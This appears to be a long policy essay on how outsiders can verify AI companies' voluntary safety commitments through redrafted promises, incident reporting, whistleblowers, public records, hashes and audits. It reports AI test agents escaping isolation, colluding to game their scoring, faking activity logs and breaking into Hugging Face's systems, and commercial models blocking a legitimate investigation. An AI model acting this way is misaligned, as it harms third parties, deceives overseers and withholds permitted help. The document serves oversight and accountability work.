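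The voluntary commitments that AI companies made in 2023 had a trigger that was clear at the time. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The trigger is less clear now, because "current" could mean July 2023, which would cover almost every major model released since then, or the time of each release, which would exempt a company that always releases the second-best model.

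A breach is even harder for outsiders to recognise when the rule's trigger is secret. In June 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". The law firm DWT (2026) noted that the government could then widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Companies agreed to the resulting voluntary testing framework in August, and Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders who do not know which models the framework covers cannot tell when a company has ignored it, though officials may have good reasons to keep hacking tests out of public view.

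Deadlines work best when they are tied to a public event or a date. A company that promises to act "promptly" or "regularly" is never clearly late. The deadline in the promise above, "before releasing", is better, but a company could still give a model to selected customers and call it a preview. "Before anyone outside the company has access" covers previews but not internal use. A calendar date is clearer still, but a company that is not ready may publish something with little substance to meet it.

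Outsiders cannot see most safeguards directly, so the rule should require the company to publish something whose absence anyone would notice. This could be a signed statement, published on the day of release, that gives the date monitoring began and the name of the executive who checked. A false statement is harder to catch than a missing one, but the executive has at least put their name to it. A statement that describes the safeguards in too much detail can help attackers, and a company may put more work into the statement than into the monitoring.

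Finally, the drafter must say who can change or end the rule, and with how much notice. In 2023 the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Whether California's SB 53 met that condition is debatable, and nobody has the authority to decide. A fixed notice period is easier to check, but a company that finds its rule was a mistake must keep following it until the period ends.

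A redraft of the original promise might read:

> Example Labs and its affiliates will not give anyone outside the company access to a model unless an independent tester has published its score on the named hacking test. If the score is above 60 percent, they will monitor every request from the first day of access. On that day they will publish a statement naming the model, the score, the time monitoring began and the executive who checked it. They may relax this rule only by publishing the new text at least 90 days before it takes effect.

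The critic and the friend could now agree on whether a score or statement was missing, but they could still disagree about whether the monitoring was really on. The rule would also not cover a dangerous model that scored 59 percent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out, "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four "layers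 of controls and audits":

1. Robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
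4. An independent committee of the board to oversee this work, receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The signatories may well have a moral duty to keep their word, but the accord is not enforceable because it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported.

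Among supporters of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI, Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start", and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways. Others wanted legal duties. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet and society research centre, said that only robust liability, regulation and a change in race dynamics would reduce the risks (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal, though her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter audit rules. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

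Wheeler's objection holds when the six choices are applied to the accord's text. The accord is clear about whom it binds because it names the companies, although Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. There is a minor ambiguity, since Musk signed for xAI but the White House's later statement lists its parent company, SpaceX. The required acts are mostly standards, such as "robust" controls. The promise about hacking looks easier to check because the victim of a break-in may notice it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. But the companies promised controls, so after another such incident a signatory could say that its controls were robust and failed anyway.

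The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and the White House published five dates. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists them and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as the last row below shows.

| Commitment | Deadline | Could an outsider see it broken? |
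|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Hardly. A company can point to safety staff it already has. |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Only in part. Journalists can ask for the auditor's name, but the company has not promised to give it. |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if no roadmap appears. A vague one would be harder to fault. |
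| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | No. Each company can write its own and keep them private. |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | No. The companies promised only to "aim to" hold it. |
| Complete the external audit | None | No. The audit can never be late. |

The roadmap is the only promise whose breach outsiders could see, because it has to be announced. The wording on the board committee, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from the White House statement, is so loose that a company could miss the meeting without breaking its promise. A company could also hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report in 2029 and still meet every deadline on the list. The report's scope is unclear too, because under the accord the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls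 work, whereas under the December statement the auditor is to "monitor model safety".

The companies had some reason to be vague. They had only two months to prepare, and a fixed date for finishing could encourage quick, shallow audits. Neither point explains why they did not promise to name their auditors. The commitment could be rewritten like this:

> By 31 December 2026, each signatory will publish the name of its external auditor and a list of the controls the auditor will assess. By 30 June 2027, it will publish the auditor's signed finding on each control: working, not working, or unable to tell. If the auditor has not finished, the signatory will publish the auditor's own explanation by the same date. A signatory may change these terms only by publishing the change 60 days before the next deadline.

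On 1 July 2027 anyone could look at the six companies' websites and see who had complied. However, companies would have a reason to list controls that are easy to pass, and auditors could avoid a judgement by answering "unable to tell". Publishing "not working" might also show attackers which controls to target, so a company would need a short, fixed period to repair a serious weakness first. The new wording still leaves the auditor dependent on the company that pays it, so the findings could be too lenient.

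### When the author can rewrite the rule

A company can also escape a well-drafted rule by changing it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability, it would put a certain safeguard in place or pause development. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause if Anthropic could not meet the safety thresholds. Nobody could call this a breach, because Anthropic was free to replace its own policy.

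Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained in remarks quoted by Gallagher that it had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the capabilities in question. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave *TIME* a different reason, saying that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

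A company has a reason to deny that its model is dangerous when it judges this for itself and admitting danger is very costly. Suppose a developer is unsure whether its model has a dangerous capability. If it wrongly says no, it expects to lose 120 in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. If it says yes, it must pause, which costs 100 but prevents that loss. A developer that considers only its own costs will say yes only when it thinks the capability is more than about 83 percent likely (100/120). If saying yes led only to extra monitoring that cost 10 and worked equally well, it would say yes at anything above about 8 percent. The stricter rule can therefore produce fewer admissions of danger, even if nobody lies, because tests of dangerous capabilities often give mixed results that staff have to interpret.

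A drafter can reduce this pressure by letting an outside body decide whether the trigger has been met, but then the company has to give that body access to the model. The rule could instead reverse the burden of proof, so that the safeguard applies unless tests rule the capability out. That would hold back some harmless models, and the company would still be judging its own tests. The rule could also require lighter measures when the evidence is weak and a pause only when it is strong, but the lighter measures might not be enough if the capability turns out to be real.

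There is a good case for letting companies revise their rules. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford argues that it is hard to regulate poorly understood risks in advance, and that voluntary practice can show what works before governments write it into law. He notes that the voluntary safety practices of early airlines later became the basis of American aviation regulation. Companies may also promise more if they know they can revise their promises later. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. In Gallagher's account, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. She sees this as an effort to minimise legal commitments. If she is right, Anthropic might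 have written a weaker voluntary policy had it been unable to change it.

Openly revising a rule is also more honest than straining the meaning of the old text. Everyone could see that Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but a generous reading of its own test results would have been very hard to detect.

The case against relying on voluntary promises is that a company is most likely to drop one when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when other people need it most. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard safety frameworks once they became inconvenient. Companies have dropped other kinds of promises too. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but by February 2025 it had removed the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that the change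 may have been justified, but he still thinks companies can abandon voluntary commitments for any reason and face few immediate repercussions.

In the previous section's first example, the developer kept the rule because it expected to lose 13.5 by secretly skipping its monitoring and to gain only 10. Suppose it can openly delete the monitoring requirement. Everyone finds out, but customers and partners mind a revision less than a broken promise, so the developer loses only 1 per period instead of 3. At the same discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 9 today, less than the gain of 10, so the developer rewrites the rule. To prevent this, customers and partners would have to react strongly enough that the developer loses at least about 1.1 per period, or about 37 percent of what it loses after a proven breach.

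Companies should therefore be allowed to revise their rules, but changes that weaken a rule should take longer. A company could tighten a rule at once, but would have to publish any relaxation 90 days ahead, with its reasons and both the old and new text. The relaxation would not apply to any model already in training. If skipping a safeguard would let a developer release a model six weeks before a rival, a 90-day wait removes that advantage. SB 53 requires no such advance notice. Companies would need an exception for emergencies, such as a safeguard that turns out to leak customers' data, and the exception should expire after a few weeks so that it does not become the usual way to change the rule.

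Notice periods do not address Kaplan's complaint about competitors. Gallagher also thinks that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. A company could state in advance when its duty to pause would lapse, for example if another developer released a model above the same threshold without the safeguard. Outsiders could then check whether a rival had done so, instead of taking the company's word that competition left it no choice. However, such a clause could let one reckless developer free all the others from their promises.

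## Collecting evidence and keeping a record without inspectors or a registry

Even with the redrafted promise in the previous section, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has switched its monitoring on. The developer's logs would show this, but few outsiders have a right to read them. Most have to rely on what the developer publishes, what the law makes it report, what its employees disclose, what its victims notice and what independent testers find. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, California would have to enforce SB 53 through media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

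### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), and Hugging Face noticed it first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier lab (quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

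OpenAI learned of the break-in after Hugging Face, the victim. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post appeared. Staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke on or around 20 July. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day. A spokeswoman said Reuters' account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's technical report in August confirmed the account's main point, that the company had not known about the breach for a week.

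The public therefore heard about the intrusion first from the victim, Hugging Face, which could not name the culprit, and later from OpenAI, which was responsible. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might not have searched its logs when it did.

### The developer's own reports

A developer's records can show when monitoring ran, who turned it off and who knew. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore report honestly and still leave out anything it never looked for.

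At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The company found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. It already had the evidence, but a sincere report written before the review would have mentioned none of these cases. One company's disclosure can thus raise the chance that others discover their own breaches.

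A developer can also choose how to word its findings and what period to search. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its review so far had not identified other activity at the same "level of severity or scale". In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. The July statement may still have been accurate, since a hijacked website is arguably less serious, but readers could not have learned about the website from it. OpenAI also decided which dates METR's inquiry into the incident could cover, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May.

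A company's statement that "we found no other incidents" means little unless it gives the number of logs searched, the dates they covered and the systems left out. Access to the logs is better still. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Delangue asked OpenAI to release a redacted version.

Logs can disappear, so the first step is to ask the company to keep them. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve 11 categories of records. These included internal reviews of the incident, records of earlier intrusions by its models, and complaints or recommendations about safeguards during testing. The attorneys general warned that a court could sanction OpenAI for failing to keep the records if a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that OpenAI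 protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly.

The letter did not give the attorneys general access to any documents, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to explain a missing log as routine deletion. California's Attorney General was investigating separately. A customer or victim with a possible legal claim can send a similar letter naming the model, the systems and the dates.

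### Mandatory incident reports

A company must file a compulsory report even if doing so embarrasses it. California's form must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These few facts would be enough to start an investigation.

SB 53 did not require a critical safety incident report for the Hugging Face incident. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or enormous property damage, and nobody reported any of these.

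The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, is harder to rule out. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A critic could argue that the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A defender of the company could answer that everything began inside a test, and that agents trying to cheat on it did not show the increased catastrophic risk that the definition also requires. The state's reading is reasonable, but it is not the only one the wording allows.

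An earlier version of the law covered more incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes that lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower scope, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair concern, because an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. According to *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide how to sort incident information.

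Harm is a poor test of which incidents to record, though, because a near miss can reveal the same failure as a disaster. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files. Delangue had called for compulsory disclosure of such incidents 18 days before OpenAI's request.

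Even with a well-chosen category, the developer controls when the reporting deadline starts. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so a company that seldom checks its logs will have little to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether there were no incidents in a given year or whether companies failed to report them. A rule could require each developer to publish a signed statement every three months giving the number of incidents it reported, even if that was zero, and the share of its test logs it reviewed. Outsiders would then notice if a statement was missing. A company that published a false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework could face a penalty under SB 53's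 ban on misleading statements.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can supply facts that no outside test can reveal, such as a manager's decision to leave the monitoring off. California's SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, but the list does not include journalists or watchdog groups.

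The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. Because the law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the engineer in charge of monitoring could report that the monitoring was off even if nobody had been harmed.

An employee who claims retaliation has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief and award legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, except those the disclosure accuses.

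Critics of SB 53 object mainly to how few people its whistleblower protections cover. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and all employees, the San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025. Amendments between 2 and 5 September removed most of them, although an expert group convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that with wider protections, more people could use them unfairly against companies and expose trade secrets.

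SB 53 protects the employees it covers when they report a violation. The San Francisco Public Press went too far in writing that they were protected only after injury or death, or if they predicted a catastrophe, and the article's own comparison table lists violations among the things an employee can report. Other employees are still protected by California's general whistleblower law. A marketing employee can rely on that law when telling the authorities that the company has broken its framework, but doesn't have SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

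The criticism is stronger for contractors because they often outnumber employees in the AI industry. If a company gives its monitoring work to a contractor, for whatever reason, fewer people can safely report that the monitoring has stopped. The company can also restrict access to the logs so that a leak could have come from only two or three people. Former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told Congress that departing staff could lose their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but it does not specify whether a company may take back equity from someone who speaks out, so a court might have to decide whether that is retaliation.

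An insider can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and may have seen only part of what happened. Whoever receives a tip should ask which system was involved, on what dates, and which record would confirm the story. The answers make a later request for evidence much more precise, but they may never become public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of the reports, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

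### Victims and outside testers

Victims have evidence that the developer does not control. Hugging Face used its log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline of the attack and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own computers. Other organisations that expect to investigate attacks would benefit from having such a model ready.

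But a victim sees only its own side of an incident. Hugging Face could tell what had happened on its servers but not who was responsible, and a smaller organisation might not have noticed the break-in. OpenAI later found that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, but it did not name those services publicly. A victim may also want the developer's help or future business, and a private settlement can keep its evidence from the public. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders after the break-in, but Delangue kept asking for the logs and for compulsory disclosure.

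Independent testers can study a released model without anyone's cooperation. They can measure how often it lies or assists with an attack, publish their method, and let others repeat the test. But they cannot test a model that the company keeps to itself. One of the models behind the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and for the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Testing the public product would not have revealed either fact.

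Monitoring is also hard to test from outside. A tester could send requests that resemble the start of an attack and see whether the company blocks the account. If it doesn't, the monitoring may be off, or the company may have recorded the requests without acting on them.

Developers can prepare a model specially for a test. In April 2025 Meta entered Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, but the version it entered was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Testers can guard against this by using ordinary paid accounts, saving the raw answers with the date and model version, and repeating the test after each update.

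In the earlier example, the rule held only if the chance of detecting a breach was at least 37 percent. If these five sources each had an independent 10 percent chance of revealing the breach, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. But the sources often fail together. A developer that keeps no logs weakens its own report, its incident reporting and its employees' ability to prove what they saw. If only victims and testers were left, the combined chance would fall to 19 percent.

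### A record that people have a reason to check

Evidence also has to reach people who will act on it later. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how a record could do this even if nobody could force a debtor to pay. Their example was the law merchant, the commercial law that medieval traders are supposed to have applied through private judges at places such as the Champagne fairs.

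In their model, traders meet a new partner in each period and never meet the same one again. If both are honest, each gains 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains more, say 2, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A cheated trader cannot retaliate later, so honesty depends on what future partners know. Each meeting goes through six steps:

1. Each trader may pay a small fee to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
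2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A cheated trader may complain to the judge, which also costs something, but only after having paid for the check in step 1.
4. The judge finds out what happened and awards damages if an honest trader was cheated.
5. The cheat either pays or refuses, and nobody can force payment.
6. If the cheat refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

Anyone who checks the record will cheat a trader who has refused to pay, until that trader pays and regains good standing. The third step gives every trader a selfish reason to check. Checking costs money, so traders would otherwise be tempted to skip it and rely on others to keep cheats away. But a trader who skips the check loses the right to complain, and the partner, who can see this, will cheat.

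Write Q for the fee, C for the cost of complaining, J for the damages and α for what a cheat gains from an honest partner. If paying damages of J costs the cheat exactly J, the system works when

max(α − 1, C) ≤ J ≤ δ(1 − Q) / (1 − δ)

The damages must cancel the extra profit from cheating, and they must cover the cost of complaining or victims will not complain. They cannot exceed the value of future honest trade, or the cheat will give up that trade rather than pay. With α = 2, C = 0.5, Q = 0.1 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, any award between 1 and 8.1 works. If δ falls to 0.5, future trade is worth only 0.9, and no award is both large enough to deter cheating and small enough that a cheat will pay it. When the system works, nobody cheats and the record stays empty, but traders keep paying to consult it.

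The model assumes that the judge can discover the truth and that a cheat cannot return under a new name. It also needs an honest record-keeper. Milgrom, North and Weingast show that the prospect of losing future fees can stop a judge from extorting bribes from traders. The historical evidence for the model is less secure. Edwards and Ogilvie, who also disputed the story of the Maghribi traders, argue that the Champagne fairs relied on public courts and the protection of rulers.

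Several of these conditions are easy to meet for frontier AI. There are few developers, they cannot easily change their names, and looking one up could take almost no time or money. But customers lack a private reason to look, because a company that buys access to a model gains nothing by first checking whether the developer kept its safety promises to the public. A buyer, lender or insurer could create a reason by making part of its contract depend on the check. For example, an insurer could cover losses from an AI system only if the customer had consulted the record before buying. Because there is also no judge whose findings everyone accepts, a volunteer record should hold evidence and open questions, and should not list anyone as guilty.

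### A minimal record for AI rules

Volunteers could start by keeping a dated copy of every version of every safety framework. A simple program can save each company's page once a day and note any change. A second copy in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, protects against the volunteers' own mistakes. These copies show when a company published a text but not when it began to use it, which under SB 53 may have been up to 30 days earlier.

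The next part lists each promise with its exact wording, a link to the saved copy, the deadline and the evidence to look for. It should also list governments' duties.

| Who must act | What is due | Deadline | What a volunteer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six signatories of the White House accord | A roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether each company has announced one |
| California's Department of Technology | Recommendations on which developers SB 53 should cover | 1 January 2027 | Whether the Legislature has received them |
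| Large developers under SB 53 | A review of the framework | At least once a year | Often nothing, because a review that changes nothing need not leave a public trace |

The day after a deadline, a volunteer looks for evidence that the rule was followed and records "found" or "not found", with the time and the places searched. "Not found" is more accurate than "broken", because the document may be somewhere the volunteer didn't look. Rules that nobody can check are still worth listing, because the list then shows which rules need redrafting.

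Every statement in the incident log needs a source, and old entries must stay in the log when the facts change. On 16 July, volunteers would have had to list the developer behind the Hugging Face break-in as unknown. On 21 July, they could have added OpenAI's name while leaving the first version visible. They would then have had two accounts of the discovery. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but Reuters' sources said the team did so only after the victim's post. Both could be true, since staff may have read the post and then found the activity themselves. The log should give each account with its source and date, and leave the question open until better evidence arrives.

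### What a hash can prove

Some documents are too sensitive to publish, such as a test report that describes how to get around a safeguard. A company can still make later changes to the report detectable by publishing its hash, a short code calculated from the file with a standard formula. Anyone with the same file will get the same code, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its code or make a different file that produces the same code.

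Suppose an internal report contains only the character "9", meaning that monitoring started nine days late. On 1 March the company publishes the report's hash, which begins 19581e27 under SHA-256, a widely used formula. In October an auditor asks for the report and calculates the hash of the file the company hands over. If the file contains "0" instead, its hash begins 5feceb66, and the auditor knows that this is not the file from March. A matching hash proves that the file existed by 1 March and that nobody has altered it since.

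The match does not prove that monitoring started nine days late. The author may have been wrong or lying, and the file could have been years old in March. The auditor also cannot use the hash to obtain the report if the company refuses to hand it over or says it has lost the file.

The company could cheat by publishing hashes of both "0" and "9" without saying what they are, then revealing whichever suits it. Each hash should therefore have a public label, such as "monitoring report, model X, February", and the record should accept only one hash per label. If the company corrects the report, it can add a second hash labelled as a correction. Anyone could also find the secret answer in a moment by hashing every number from 0 to 365. To prevent this, the company adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveals the string only to those who receive the report.

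A company can quietly replace a hash on its own website, so a date published only there is unreliable. Sending the hash to the volunteer record on the same day solves this. Hashes would be especially useful for redacted documents. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years but does not require a hash, so an investigator in the fourth year may have no independent way to tell whether the text has changed.

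### Existing trackers

Several organisations already keep parts of such a record. The Midas Project tracks changes to companies' policies and has graded companies on the commitments they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It also campaigns for stricter conduct, so readers should be able to check its judgements against saved copies of the original texts.

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from anyone. Editors decide which ones to include, group reports of the same event, and let the organisations involved add a response. This is a good way to handle disputed facts, though it depends on editors having enough time. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to collect and classify news stories about AI incidents. Its monitor can cover far more stories, but press errors may pass straight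 into the data. Both depend heavily on what becomes public. A tracker that followed the news would have missed the hijacking of the German website until September, four months after it happened.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. Grades are easy for a busy customer to use but hard to correct, because each one combines many facts and opinions. A company that disproves one fact cannot tell how much its grade should change. A scorecard is more useful if it shows the evidence and judgement behind each part of the grade.

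Corrections deserve as much effort as new entries. In the earlier example with a 50 percent chance of detection, the rule stopped holding once the chance of a false alarm rose above about 3 percent. A tracker could send each new allegation to the company and allow seven days for a reply, but publish urgent safety information at once and mark it as unconfirmed. It should show every correction beside the original entry, with the date and the editor's name. A second group with different funding could keep its own copy of the record and publish a hash of it each month. If the two groups' hashes for the same month differed, they could compare entries to find where the copies differed.

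## Using auditors that the company chooses and pays

An auditor can read the server logs that victims, volunteers and independent testers never see. But the developer usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what it may look at. Illinois will let developers hire their own auditors when its audits begin in 2028, and the White House accord lets its six signatories do the same. Such audits can still reveal a great deal, as two inquiries in 2026 did, but they are less reliable the more the developer could influence the result.

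### What an auditor needs

In the earlier example, a developer promised to monitor a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks. An auditor that sees only the written monitoring policy can confirm that the policy exists. It needs the logs to learn that monitoring began nine days late, and probably interviews with staff to learn why. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes and the company's records of its safety decisions.

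Companies have good reason to limit auditors' access, because an auditor can leak secrets or get hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

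The auditor must also understand the systems it examines. A log may show monitoring as "enabled" when the software only recorded requests and blocked none. The best way to check is to attack the system. In 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. People who can do such work may know little about judging a company's governance. Desai points out that neither technical nor assurance experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

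The auditor has to be free to publish its findings. A developer may reasonably want to remove details that would help attackers or rivals, but the auditor should at least be able to tell readers that something was removed and whether its conclusions depend on it.

The auditor should be independent of the developer. If it hopes to be hired again next year, it has a reason to call a nine-day delay immaterial. An auditor that helped design the monitoring would have to criticise its own work to report a flaw in it. Even an honest auditor can mislead the public if the developer chooses which period it examines and leaves out the month when the problem occurred.

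### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At a low level, the auditor mostly takes the company's information on trust and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

| Level | Access and scope | Confidence | Status in January 2026 |
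|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides; mainly covers a particular system | Limited, because the company could mislead the auditor | The best existing practice; the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements; looks at risks across the company | Greater, but the auditor still takes some things on trust | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
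| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across systems, organisation and risks | High, but short of ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to verify the company's claims even if it tries to deceive the auditor | The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit could therefore find that a developer's logs show continuous monitoring without ruling out that the developer had edited them. Such an audit may be enough for a customer who mainly worries about carelessness, but not for a rival that will drop its own safeguards if it suspects cheating.

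Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI companies or insure AI risks, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The paper's scale is still useful because it requires an auditor to state what it accepted without checking. The paper also calls for findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An audit of a company's monitoring in March provides little evidence about a model the company updated in April.

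### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another during a hacking test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were given impossible tasks, and they worked together to trick the software that would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

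Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI, four more than originally planned. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). To read them all, each person would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked some of its work by hand.

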